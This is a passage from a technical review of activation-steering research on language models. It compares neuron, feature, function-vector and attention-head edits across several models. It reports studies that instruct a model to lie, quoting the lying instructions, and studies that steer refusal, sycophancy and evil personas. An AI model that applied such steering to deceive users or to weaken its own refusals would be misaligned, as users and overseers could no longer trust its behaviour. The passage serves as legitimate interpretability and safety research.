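Much of the philosophical text was also poor. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 avoided repeated phrases and used a reasonably varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The usual automatic check, which looks for repeated words and very short outputs, flagged none of them.

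This casts some doubt on the upper end of Liu's windows. A strength of +500 is about 0.6 of the average residual stream norm at generated tokens in this model, well below the 1.37 at which random neurons made Liu's text incoherent in Qwen3-4B. The two results come from different models, but they also use different tests of coherence. Liu counts English text as coherent if at least 30% of its adjacent word pairs are distinct, and a stricter test could lower the upper end of some windows. The arithmetic results are safer because they required a correct product.

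The effect was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B. Steering a feature with a similar label at a strength of −200 reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, while answers written in a collective "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. Vocabulary was almost as varied as without steering, and 88.9% of the answers passed the stricter test. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features for similar switches and found no more. But their screening rule would have missed the original disclaimer feature, and Qwen's text was already deteriorating at the strengths that changed its style. Nobody yet knows, therefore, how common such mislabelled features are.

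Testing features one at a time can also miss effects that appear only when several are changed together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that turning down any one of three Qwen features, associated with philosophy, disclaimers and wonder, to −500 left recipes and car-repair instructions intact. Turning down all three together produced a soup recipe headed "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY", with meaningless codes in place of ingredients. Such codes appeared in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with none of 360 when the researchers turned down five other sets of three features by the same total amount, and 6 of 2,400 when they used random directions of about the same size.

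The result was less clear in Llama-3.1-8B. Turning down three features damaged 5 of 24 outputs on ordinary tasks (20.8%), while turning down one of them with the same total strength damaged 3 of 24 (12.5%), a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the apparent interaction between features may come from the greater total strength of turning down several at once.

### Spreading the edit over a small set

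If units interact, choosing the best ones separately and editing them all at the same strength is unlikely to give the best set. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, choose the set and the strengths together. The units they call neurons are single dimensions of attention-head outputs, taken before the output matrix, whereas Liu edited feed-forward neurons.

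The method starts from positive prompts, which contain ten worked examples of a task, and negative prompts for the same task, which contain none. Ernst and colleagues first rank the units by how much each should raise the correct answer's score, using a form of attribution patching with a modified gradient that is less erratic than the raw one. The top-ranked units form the first set. An optimiser then adjusts which units are in the set and how strongly to shift each one, to make the correct answer more likely. It takes up to 50 steps and restarts from several slightly altered starting points, because the first set may be poor.

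A test by Ernst and colleagues in Llama 3.2 3B shows why the extra steps help. On English-to-French translation, editing some of the 16 top-ranked units individually lowered the correct answer's score. The best strength also differed from unit to unit, even after scaling by the activation difference, and the best strengths for a pair depended on both units. The inference-time intervention formula uses a single α for every unit, so it cannot account for this variation.

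Ernst and colleagues tested 12 tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, on Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Editing between 1 and 64 units, less than 0.1% of those available, was usually enough to make the model do the task without examples. These edits often worked as well as putting ten examples in the prompt. They also outperformed function vectors, which are dense directions computed from the outputs of attention heads. Small sets of units worked clearly better when spread over several layers than when kept in one.

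Ernst and colleagues succeeded on Gemma where Liu failed, but the results don't conflict, because Ernst and colleagues edited heads, could use dozens of units at once, and steered towards simple tasks. Their test prompts contained new words but, like the fitting prompts, had no worked examples and asked for the next token. The results therefore show that the edit carries over to new items, which is easier than carrying over to a new prompt style. On AxBench, which tests steering towards several hundred concepts in open-ended text, the method needed larger sets of units and only matched recent alternatives.

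Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, also edit single dimensions. They choose them by counting how often, across a set of contrast pairs, a dimension is higher on the positive member than on the negative one. A dimension that is higher in 90 of 100 pairs scores 0.9, as does one that is lower in 90 of 100. Counting avoids a bias towards later layers, where activations tend to be larger. They then edit the highest-scoring dimensions, at most 100, anywhere in the model.

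Their edit multiplies the activation instead of adding a constant:

x′ = x + γ·x

Here γ is the dimension's score times an overall strength, with a minus sign if the dimension is usually lower on positive examples. With an overall strength of 1 and a score of 0.9, an activation of 5 becomes 9.5 and an activation of 0.1 becomes 0.19. The size of the edit therefore depends on the prompt, and the edit does almost nothing where the dimension is inactive. The edit can also push an activation the wrong way. If a dimension is typically −1 on good answers and −2 on bad ones, γ is positive because the dimension is higher on good answers, but the formula turns −2 into −3.8, which is further from −1.

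To illustrate the case for small edits, Feng and colleagues steered one attention head in LLaMA2-7B-Chat on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. The unsteered model answered 70.52% correctly. Steering the whole head gave 71.56% with inference-time intervention and 73.70% with a newer method called SADI. Steering just one of the head's 128 dimensions gave 74.53%. Steering four helpful dimensions together raised accuracy further, and adding two harmful ones reduced the gain. Steering the whole head changes the helpful and harmful dimensions together, which would explain why it did worse.

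The 74.53% is probably somewhat inflated, as it is the best result from a sweep of 32 dimensions. It may also reflect a preference for one answer word. In Feng and colleagues' printed example, the correct answer is "yes", and the edit raises "yes" and lowers "no". An edit that favoured "yes" on every question would produce the same result in that example, just as directions that followed answer letters looked correct under the original lettering. However, Feng and colleagues report that the full method outperformed whole-block steering on commonsense questions, mathematics and open-ended writing in several models, so a preference for "yes" cannot account for all of its gains.

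### Polysemanticity and side effects

Editing fewer units can still cause side effects, because a single neuron can serve several functions, a property called polysemanticity. Suppose a neuron is active both on insults and on medical terms for parts of the body. Turning it down could make the model less abusive but also worse at answering medical questions. Splitting a head into dimensions separates helpful units from harmful ones, but it cannot separate two functions within the same unit. Polysemanticity can also make an edit's effect depend on the prompt, because a neuron's second function matters only on prompts that use it.

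Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, deal with this by adjusting every feed-forward neuron a little instead of a few neurons a lot. They estimate two quantities for each neuron. The benefit b is how much scaling the neuron up would help the target behaviour, measured by the probability of chosen words in the model's own responses. The cost k is how sensitive the model's predictions on general text are to the same change. They then multiply the neuron's activation by

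1 + c · b / (k + λ)

where c sets the overall strength and λ is a small constant that prevents huge changes to neurons with almost no cost. If c is 0.1 and λ is negligible, a neuron with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1 gets a factor of 1.2. A neuron with a larger benefit of 3 but a cost of 10 gets only 1.03. A negative benefit gives a factor below 1. Wu and colleagues also cap how far any factor can move from 1, and build the factors into the weights so that the edit adds no computation when the model runs.

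The largest reduction in toxicity that Wu and colleagues highlight is for Qwen3-4B. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that can lead to offensive text, the share of prompts with toxic outputs fell from 19.17% to 1.00%, with no loss in average capability. On TruthfulQA, the hallucination rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 17.75% to 0.75%, while its average capability fell by 0.06 points. They fitted and tested each edit on data from the same benchmark, so the results provide little evidence about other prompt styles.

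Their safety experiment is a better test of transfer because they fitted the edit on one collection of harmful requests and tested it on another, HarmBench. The share of successful attacks on Qwen3-4B fell from 15.50% to 1.75%, while average capability fell by 1.11 points. The edit therefore worked on prompts from a different source, though these were also harmful requests.

The formula has two weaknesses. It estimates the benefit from a gradient, so it would leave a neuron like Liu's arithmetic switch almost unchanged. It also treats the harm from changing each neuron as independent of the others, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features that did little harm separately and much more together. Small changes to each neuron should limit both errors, since gradients are most accurate close to the unedited model, but the errors may be a larger problem when a stronger edit is needed.

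## Attention heads that carry a task, tested across model families

Ernst and colleagues compared their small sets of units with function vectors, an earlier way to make a model do a task without showing it examples. A function vector also starts from components ranked by causal effect, but these are whole attention heads. One study tried function vectors on 36 models, far more than any edit described so far, so they are a good test of whether a way of choosing heads carries over between models.

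### How a function vector works

A language model can often pick up a task from examples in its prompt. After ten pairs such as "hot, cold" and "tall, short", it will complete "big" with "small", though nothing in the prompt mentions opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that carry information about which task the examples show.

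They record each head's output at the last token of 100 prompts, each containing ten examples of one task, and take the average. Call this average ā(h, t) for head h and task t. They then scramble other prompts by pairing each example word with a random answer, which makes the right answer to the final question less likely. Finally, they set one head's output to its average from the good prompts and measure how much of the lost probability comes back:

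effect(h) = P(right answer | scrambled prompt, head h set to ā(h, t)) − P(right answer | scrambled prompt)

To use invented numbers, if the model gives "small" a probability of 0.04 after scrambled examples and 0.19 with one head patched, that head's effect is 0.15. For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, Todd and colleagues averaged the effect over 25 scrambled prompts for each of 18 tasks. This gives one ranking of heads, which they use for every task. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the top-ranked heads:

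v(t) = Σ ā(h, t), summed over the top heads

They add v(t) to the residual stream about a third of the way up the layers, at the last token of a prompt without examples.

Each head's output is taken after its output matrix, so vectors from heads in different layers have the same dimension and can be summed. v(t) also contains whatever these heads output on every prompt in the same format, regardless of the task, because no contrasting activation is subtracted from it, as one would be for a mean-difference direction.

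The table shows how many heads they summed in each model.

| Model | Parameters | Heads in the model | Heads summed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 448 | 10 | 2.2% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 1,600 | 50 | 3.1% |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 2,816 | 50 | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 5,120 | 100 | 2.0% |

The share of heads is similar across models because Todd and colleagues set it that way. In GPT-J, accuracy on most tasks levelled off at about ten heads, and they then scaled the number roughly in proportion to model size. We therefore can't tell from these counts how many heads a larger model needs.

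### The original results

In the main test, the prompt gives a single word and a space for the answer, with no hint of the task. On six simple tasks, such as giving an antonym, a plural or a capital city, GPT-J scored 5.5% on these prompts without the function vector and 57.5% with it. GPT-NeoX rose from 6.7% to 57.1%, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 8.2% to 83.8%. On 34 other tasks, scores with the vector were lower, at 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for the same Llama 2 model. The main scores count only words that the model gets right when given ten examples, but removing this condition hardly changed GPT-J's results.

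Choosing heads seemed to matter, since GPT-J scored only 9.5% when Todd and colleagues instead averaged the whole residual stream at one layer and added that average.

With the antonym vector added, GPT-J averaged 40.0% accuracy across 20 other templates, which used different labels and separators around the words, compared with 6.2% without it. The paper describes this as similar to the result with the original template, but it is 17.5 points lower, and the standard deviation was 16.7 points. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the start of a sentence about what the word "limitless" means, the edited model continued with "finite". Across five sentence openings, the antonym vector succeeded between 46.0% and 67.7% of the time. The English-to-French vector was more sensitive to wording, scoring 51.2% after one opening and 19.0% after another. This is decent evidence that the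 vectors still work when the wording changes, but all of it comes from one old model.

Gao and colleagues' results with answer letters raise the question of whether a function vector only makes certain output words more likely. Passing the vector for capitals through the model's output matrix does give names of capitals. To test whether favouring certain words was enough to produce the effect, Todd and colleagues optimised new vectors to favour the same top 100 tokens in the same proportions. For antonyms, the new vector scored 4.8%, against 48.2% for the original. For capitals, it scored 58.1%, against 83.2%, so favouring city names may account for a good part of that effect.

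Adding a fixed vector v could not by itself turn each word into its antonym. If it turned "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", adding it twice would change nothing, so v would have to be zero. Later layers must therefore do most of the computation that finds the antonym. Consistent with this, adding the vector near the end of the network had almost no effect.

### Function vectors in 36 models

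*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation in both directions between English and each of French, Spanish, German and Italian.

They also searched a much wider range of settings, trying every layer, eight head counts from 2 to 1,024, and eight strengths from 0.5 to 64. That makes 2,048 combinations in a 32-layer model with at least 1,024 heads. They compared the best result with the model's own accuracy when given five examples. The table shows the share of model-task pairs that recovered at least a given fraction of that accuracy. The bottom row is for task vectors, which involve no choice of heads.

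| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The default settings keep the strength at 1 and try two head counts (2 and 16 in smaller models, 2 and 64 in larger ones), but still use the best layer. With these settings, more than half of the combinations recovered less than half of the five-example accuracy. The full search raised many of them to at least half, so much of the apparent failure came from using settings that suited GPT-J.

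The other 24% of combinations are more worrying, because no layer, strength or head count that Da Silva and colleagues tried recovered half of the accuracy. Their search should also have inflated the scores, since they picked the best of up to 2,048 on the same 50 word pairs they used for testing. However, they scored only the model's first predicted token, which would have missed Liu's arithmetic neuron.

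Da Silva and colleagues found that translation out of English was hard to steer in many models, but otherwise saw almost no pattern in where steering worked across models and tasks. The best layer and steering strength also varied between models and tasks, so a researcher can't reuse the values from a paper on another model.

### How many heads carry the task?

The clearest contrast is between two models of about the same size on the task of naming capitals. In GPT-J, a function vector built from just 2 of 448 heads (0.4%) came close to the best score of any setting. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the vector had no useful effect until it included 128 of 1,024 heads (12.5%), and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads.

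Da Silva and colleagues take the Mistral result as evidence against the idea that a few heads carry the task. It is some evidence, but they add heads in order of rank, so a bad ranking could also make many heads look necessary. If only two heads mattered but ranked 100th and 120th, a vector built from the top 64 would fail and one built from the top 128 would work. Deciding between these explanations would require searching for a small set of heads without following the ranking, as Ernst and colleagues did on other models.

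The ranking may well be worse in newer models. In GPT-J, a few heads had large causal effects on all the tasks, but in Llama-3.1-8B the heads with large effects differed from task to task. Todd and colleagues average the effects over tasks before ranking, and *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) does the same over 37 tasks. Averaging works well if every task uses the same heads. Otherwise, a head that matters a lot but only for translation can rank low.

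The best number of heads also depended on the task. Translation into English, antonyms, past tenses and capitals usually worked best with few heads. Translation from English did poorly with 32 or fewer heads and improved with 64 or 128. Models further trained to follow instructions did better on average than their base versions, especially with many heads. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that this training makes information about the task accessible through more heads, but they did not test this directly.

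### Task vectors, which select no heads

Hendel, Geva and Globerson introduced task vectors in 2023, the same year as function vectors. To make one, the researcher runs the model on a prompt with a few examples (five, in Da Silva and colleagues' tests) and copies the whole residual stream at one layer. The researcher then runs a prompt without examples and overwrites the stream at that layer with the copy:

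r′ = r(prompt with examples)

This also overwrites the stream's information about the new question, but later attention layers can still read the question from its own tokens. The layer is the only setting to choose.

Function vectors recovered 90% of five-example accuracy in 52% of combinations after a search over head counts and strengths, but in only 20% with default settings. Task vectors, which had no comparable search, did so in 35%, and they did better than default function vectors at every threshold in the table. The comparison isn't exact, because Da Silva and colleagues did not test task vectors on Gemma 2 or OLMo 2. Still, someone who wants a method that works on a new model with little tuning has no clear reason to select heads.

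Da Silva and colleagues found that task vectors worked reasonably well on every task in GPT-J. This seems to contradict Todd and colleagues' result for the whole residual stream, which gave only 9.5% in the same model. One likely reason is that Todd and colleagues added an average to the existing stream, while a task vector replaces the stream.

Task vectors failed on many tasks in Qwen2-7B, and their performance depended heavily on the layer. Training models to follow instructions also tended to make task vectors less effective, the opposite of its effect on function vectors.

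### Eight ways of wording the same task

Da Silva and colleagues varied the model but not the wording of the prompt. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, varied the wording, using eight templates for each of 12 tasks. The antonym templates include "The opposite of X is", "antonym(X) =" and "What is the antonym of X?". Nadaf tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3.

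Each direction, which Nadaf calls a function vector, is the mean difference in the whole residual stream between 15 prompts with five examples and the same 15 prompts without examples. It involves no selected heads. Nadaf tested every vector on the template that produced it and on the other seven. The table gives the results for the base Llama model on the nine tasks where steering worked more than 10% of the time.

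| Task | No examples | Five examples | Steered, same template | Steered, other templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 46% | 76% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Synonym | 20% | 58% | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Capital city | 8% | 84% | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| English to Spanish | 56% | 86% | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Colour of an object | 3% | 49% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Past tense | 50% | 96% | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| Plural | 45% | 88% | 84.5% | 88.7% |
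| Upper case | 7% | 86% | 41.3% | 34.8% |
| First letter | 17% | 26% | 35.7% | 34.0% |

Changing the template lowered performance only slightly on most tasks. The average loss ranged from 1.9 to 5.8 percentage points across the six models. Switching between styles, such as from a question to function notation, lowered performance no more than switching between two templates of the same style.

The choice of template to fit on made a much bigger difference. When Nadaf fitted and tested the antonym vector on the same template in the base Llama model, it scored 92% with "Given the word X, the antonym is" but only 10% with "X has the opposite meaning of". The plural vector scored 100% on six templates and 16% on "X in plural form is". Vectors that did well on their own template usually did well on the others, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.93. A vector that fails on a new template may therefore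 also have done poorly on the template it was fitted on.

The cosine similarity between two templates' vectors was a poor predictor of transfer accuracy. Within each model, the task alone explained 40% to 59% of the variation in accuracy, and adding the similarity explained at most another 1.1 percentage points.

These results are encouraging, but Nadaf's test was easier than Todd and colleagues' because every template names or describes the task. The vector doesn't have to specify whether the model should give an antonym or a capital, and may only make it give a short, direct answer. Adding the antonym vector to a question about capitals would help to show whether the vector encodes the task or only this style of answer. Nadaf also reports accuracy at the best layer and strength, so the results are evidence that the direction transfers, but not that an edit tuned on one template would work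 unchanged on another.

The scoring is also lenient for one task, giving the first letter of a word. Nadaf accepts any output that contains the expected text, so a model that repeats "apple" instead of answering "a" passes. High scores on this task, which reached 77.7% in the instruction-tuned Llama, may therefore not show that the model performed it.

### Does steering follow what the model can already do?

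Nadaf found that steering worked best where the model already did fairly well without examples. Across tasks, unsteered and steered accuracy correlated at between 0.73 and 0.87 in the six models. Nadaf concludes that steering redirects abilities the model already has rather than teaching new ones.

Part of this correlation is automatic, since a model that gets half the answers right without steering will score at least 50% with steering if those answers stay right. A comparison between models on one task is more convincing. For hypernyms (naming the category a thing belongs to), the base Llama model scored 9% with five examples and 8.5% when steered. The base Gemma model scored 92% with examples and 90.2% when steered. The steering method was the same, so it probably failed in Llama because the model handles these prompts poorly.

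"Existing competence" can also mean competence at a particular prompt format. Base Mistral named the right capital only 18% of the time with five examples, and 24% when steered. A 7-billion-parameter model can almost certainly name more capitals than that, so the prompts or the scoring probably understated its ability. The low steering score is therefore weak evidence about the heads or the direction.

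Model competence can't directly explain Da Silva and colleagues' failures, because they divide each steered score by the model's accuracy with five examples. A model that can't do a task even with examples therefore needs only a low steered score to do well on this measure. By the same measure, Nadaf's steering succeeded much more often. It recovered at least half of the five-example accuracy in 66 of 72 model-task combinations, and at least 90% of it in 56. The templates that name the task may explain much of this gap. Nadaf also allowed the answer to appear anywhere in the first few tokens, while Da Silva and colleagues required it to come first.

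### Size, family or task?

In Nadaf's data, the task accounts for about 69% of the variance in the 72 same-template scores, the model for 14%, and particular combinations of the two for 17%. Two tasks that nearly always failed, spelling a word backwards and reversing the sentiment of a text, inflate the task's share. Without them, the task accounts for 47%, the model for 24%, and combinations such as hypernyms in Llama for 29%. Because of these combinations, a list of easy and hard tasks made on one model is only a rough guide to another.

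Results also vary by model family, but a model's family is a poor guide to how well steering will work. Gemma 2 had the highest average steering accuracy of the three families Nadaf tested, while Da Silva and colleagues found that function vectors worked especially poorly in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, types of attention, vocabulary sizes and other features, and found no pattern that explained which models were hard to steer. They suspect that training data may play a part, but could not test this.

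The same edit may work differently inside different families. Nadaf passed middle-layer activations through the model's output matrix to check whether steering made the right answer readable there. For object colours in the instruction-tuned Mistral, the right answer was among the top ten tokens 1.2% of the time before steering and 91.8% after it. On comparable tasks in Llama and Gemma, steering changed the final answer but left these readings almost unchanged. In an earlier study, how well a layer aligned with the output matrix strongly predicted steering success. Given Nadaf's results, choosing layers by this measure could work less well in some families than in others.

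These studies contain no evidence that larger models are harder to steer. Todd and colleagues got their best results from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and Da Silva and colleagues found that task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven of the models they tested that had at least 13 billion parameters. GPT-J and Mistral needed very different numbers of heads even though they are almost the same size.

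But these data don't isolate the effect of size. All of Nadaf's models have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Only nine of Da Silva and colleagues' 36 models have 13 billion or more, and they differ from the smaller ones in age, training data and architecture as well as size. The Pythia models would allow a cleaner test, because they come in many sizes trained on the same data, but Da Silva and colleagues included only the 6.9-billion-parameter version.

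## Attention heads chosen by their causal effect on honesty, multiple choice and style

Function vectors come from heads with large causal effects on one-word tasks. Other researchers have looked for heads behind broader behaviours. In two studies from 2023, they used models with 70 billion parameters and studied lying in one and multiple-choice questions in the other. Both models are several generations old, but the studies are still useful because the researchers changed the prompts after choosing the heads. In two studies from 2026, researchers looked for heads that shape whole answers, such as a reply in verse, in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

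### Turning instructed lies into honest answers

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) told the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat to lie about simple true-or-false statements, then looked for attention heads they could change to make it honest again. They kept only statements that the 7-billion-parameter version judged correctly with high confidence, so the larger model's wrong answers were probably not due to a lack of knowledge.

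When told to lie, the model was biased towards "False" as its first word, because it tended to put filler words before "True". Campbell and colleagues therefore wrote the start of the answer themselves, for example "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely", and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word.

The researchers ran the model with an honest system prompt and with a lying one, then copied head activations from the honest run into the lying run at the last 25 token positions. Copying every head in layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy on science facts from 2% to 63%. They then repeated the copying on 50 facts, leaving out one of these 320 heads at a time, and found 46 heads whose omission lowered accuracy. Copying only those 46 heads, 0.9% of the model's total, raised accuracy to 83%. The search was coarse because accuracy on 50 facts changes in steps of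 two percentage points, so a head that changed the model's confidence without changing any answer would have looked irrelevant.

Campbell and colleagues chose the heads using one lying prompt and one answer opening. They then tested the same heads with eight lying prompts, three openings and six topics, but always worded the question the same way. The table shows accuracy before and after patching for two of the openings, averaged over the topics. With the honest prompt, average accuracy was 86% for the first opening and 96% for the second.

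| Lying instruction | Opening "Oh that's an easy one! …" | Opening "Sure thing, I can follow your instructions. …" |
|---|---|---|
| You are a lying, deceitful AI (used to choose the heads) | 9% → 62% | 6% → 48% |
| Answer in an inaccurate manner | 10% → 40% | 16% → 66% |
| Answer in a deceptive manner | 15% → 76% | 10% → 95% |
| Answer in a lying manner | 7% → 70% | 7% → 95% |
| Under no circumstances tell the truth | 6% → 66% | 10% → 96% |
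| Manipulate your user | 5% → 55% | 34% → 87% |
| LIE ON THE FOLLOWING QUESTION | 30% → 78% | 9% → 91% |
| Say "True" if the statement is false, and the reverse | 68% → 81% | 87% → 95% |

The instruction in the last row barely made the model lie, so it is a poor test of the patch. With the other seven instructions, patched accuracy was above 50% in 96 of the 126 combinations of instruction, opening and topic. Many of the failures were on inventions and chemical elements, where the honest model also did worse with some openings.

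The instruction used to choose the heads gave some of the weakest results, so a poor result with another instruction doesn't necessarily mean that its wording was too different. The 48% is somewhat uncertain because the paper pairs it with a lower honest baseline than it reports elsewhere for the same honest prompt. Changing the opening also raised patched accuracy with "inaccurate manner" from 40% to 66%.

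This is good evidence that the same heads matter when the wording changes. It is much weaker evidence about steering, because the patch used new activations from an honest run for every prompt rather than one fixed direction. The copied activations may also have carried the answer instead of a tendency to be honest. Copying them from an honest run on a different statement would help test this. The model should still answer the current statement correctly if the heads carry honesty, and give the other statement's answer if they carry the answer.

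The probes in the same study make the second possibility plausible. In the early and middle layers, many probes trained under the honest prompt also worked under the lying prompt. After about layer 23, some were right only 10% of the time, so the signal had reversed. The model may therefore compute whether the statement is true and then flip the result around layers 19 to 23. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the reversed signal could represent truth, intent or just the answer words.

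The effect also depended heavily on the number of token positions edited. With the original prompts, copying the 46 heads at only the last token raised accuracy on science facts from 4.4% to 8.8%, while copying the same heads at the last 15 positions raised it to 70.4%.

The 46 selected heads did better than all 320 together, so leaving some heads out helped. But Campbell and colleagues did not try 46 random heads or the 46 heads with the best probes, so we can't tell how much of the result depended on how they chose the heads.

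### Heads that pick the correct letter

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, answers MMLU questions. The model has to identify the right answer and give its letter. Chinchilla gave the right letter 68% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter version did so 26% of the time, about the same as guessing. The smaller version did slightly better (32%) when scored on the text of the answers, so it seems that it could pick out some correct answers but not match them to letters.

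To find the components involved, Lieberum and colleagues multiplied the output of each head and feed-forward block by the matrix that produces the logits. This gave each component's direct effect, meaning how far it raised the correct letter's logit above the average for the four letters. Over 128 questions, 32 heads and 13 feed-forward blocks accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect. When they copied the activations of these 45 components from one question into another, the model mostly chose the letter that was correct for the first question.

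Patching components one at a time showed that a component's direct effect on the logits was an imperfect guide to its total effect. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. One head in layer 24 had a far larger total effect than its direct effect suggested, because it passes information about the correct answer to later heads. Ranking heads only by direct effect can underrate a head like this.

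Lieberum and colleagues call one group "correct letter" heads. At the last token, each of these heads computes a query, a vector that represents which item to select. It compares the query with another vector, called a key, at each answer label. It then attends to the label whose key matches best and copies that letter to the output. They could compress the queries and keys to three dimensions without reducing the heads' effect on ordinary questions. They guessed that these dimensions represented "Nth item in a list", which should work with any set of labels.

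They tested this guess by changing the prompt:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons in place of line breaks | No significant difference |
| Introductory sentence removed | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters in place of A, B, C and D | Recovered a third to half of the loss |
| Numbers in place of letters | The heads seemed to contribute nothing |

Loss here measures how little probability the model gives to the right label, and the share recovered is how much of the model's normal performance the patched attention restores. The explanation was therefore only partly right for random letters. The three dimensions seem to represent both an item's place in the list and something specific to A, B, C and D.

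The queries and keys for the new labels pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were smaller along those directions. The three-dimensional explanation therefore fails for these labels, which does not necessarily mean that the heads fail to work with other letters.

The result for numbers is harder to interpret. Chinchilla did poorly with numbered answers, which left little performance to attribute to the heads. Lieberum and colleagues also had to change the punctuation and the final line of the prompt, so the labels weren't the only difference.

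Ranking heads by causal effect does not solve the answer-letter problem that Gao and colleagues found in steering directions, as these heads show. A search for heads with a large effect on the logits of A, B, C and D will find heads that write those letters. Steering them could change which letter the model chooses without changing how it evaluates the question. The heads also turned up in a synthetic test that only required matching an option to a given word, so they have more to do with multiple choice than with the subject of the question.

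### Scoring heads on a whole response

Qualities such as verse depend on the whole response, so a single answer token measures them poorly. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each head by its effect on the probability of a complete response.

They start from 50 contrast pairs for each of three behaviours. For refusal, one pair asks how to plant a flower and how to plant a bomb. For sycophancy, the user says they love or hate a haiku and asks for a critique. For verse, the system prompt asks for prose or verse. The model answers both prompts in each pair, giving an original and a contrasting response of 128 tokens each.

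The researchers then patch each head in turn from the contrasting prompt into the original one, and compute

score(h) = log P(contrasting response | original prompt, h patched) − log P(original response | original prompt, h patched)

The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so a head can score well without controlling any particular word. Suppose that, without patching, the log probability is −200 for the verse response and −100 for the prose one, a difference of −100. If patching head A changes these to −190 and −105, its score is −85. If patching head B only makes the poem's first word more likely, changing −200 to −197, its score is −97, so head A ranks higher. The formula does not subtract the unpatched difference, but doing so wouldn't change the ranking because that difference is the same for every head.

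Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared heads chosen by patching with heads ranked by probe accuracy and with random heads, in three models. They steered between 1% and 100% of the heads at ten strengths, and counted a response as a success only if an AI judge gave it full marks for the target behaviour, relevance and fluency. With mean-difference directions, the average success rate was 51% for heads chosen by patching, 37% for those chosen by probes and 32% for random heads. Across all three steering methods, the averages were 40%, 34% and 27%.

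These averages include many settings that were too weak or too strong, so a method that works over a wide range of strengths can score well even if its best result is no better. The methods compare differently on their best results. The table shows the highest success rate at any strength for making Qwen1.5-14B refuse harmless requests.

| Share of heads steered | Chosen by patching | Chosen by probe | Random |
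|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 80% | 18% | 44% |
| 5% | 90% | 56% | 68% |
| 10% | 88% | 34% | 94% |
| 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

Causal selection helped a lot when the researchers steered only a few heads. With 10% of the heads, a random set did at least as well as a causally selected one, and so did steering every head at the lowest strength. But the random baseline is noisy. For verse in the same model, a random 5% of heads never worked at any strength, while a random 6% reached 98%. Measuring the advantage of causal selection accurately would take many random sets.

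The best selection method also depended on the edit. When the researchers replaced each head's activation with its average on contrasting prompts, instead of adding a difference, probe-chosen heads averaged 45% success on verse in Qwen, against 20% for heads chosen by patching. Attribution patching, a gradient method that needs less compute, did as well as full patching on average. But in the Qwen refusal test with 3% of the heads, its best result was 40%, against 80% for full patching.

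All these results come from the same 50 prompts that the researchers used to choose the heads and compute the directions. They also tested the best causal ranking for each model and task on other datasets. Refusal steering succeeded on roughly 40% to 80% of ordinary requests, depending on the model, and verse steering on 20% to 80% of creative writing prompts. Sycophancy steering, developed on haikus, succeeded on only 10% to 30% of questions in which an expert gives an opinion.

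Sycophancy was the easiest behaviour to steer on the original prompts, where even a random 3% of heads could reach 100% in Qwen. Every sycophancy pair used the same template and differed only in "love" or "hate", so the direction may have represented a dislike of the poem more than a willingness to disagree with the user. The edit also used a separate direction for each token position. In a prompt with a different layout, those positions would hold different kinds of words, which could weaken the effect.

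Sankaranarayanan and colleagues did not test the probe-chosen or random heads on these new datasets. Their comparison therefore supports causal selection on familiar prompts, but does not show whether it makes steering more robust to new ones.

### Three heads for personas

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) controlled six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones, by steering three heads, which they call "style modulation heads". They did this in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

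They first computed a mean-difference direction for each persona from responses to 20 questions, under five pairs of system prompts that either encouraged the persona or did not. They compared this direction before and after each attention layer and feed-forward block. It turned sharply after one attention layer, usually layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, and then stayed almost constant. Steering the output of that layer also had a much stronger effect than steering most other layers.

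To choose heads within the layer, they computed

s(h) = d(h) · D

where d(h) is the head's mean activation difference after its output matrix, and D is the same difference for the whole attention layer. Because the heads' outputs add up to the layer's output, their scores add up to the squared length of D. Each score therefore measures how much of the persona direction comes from one head. The same three heads in each model had high scores for all six personas.

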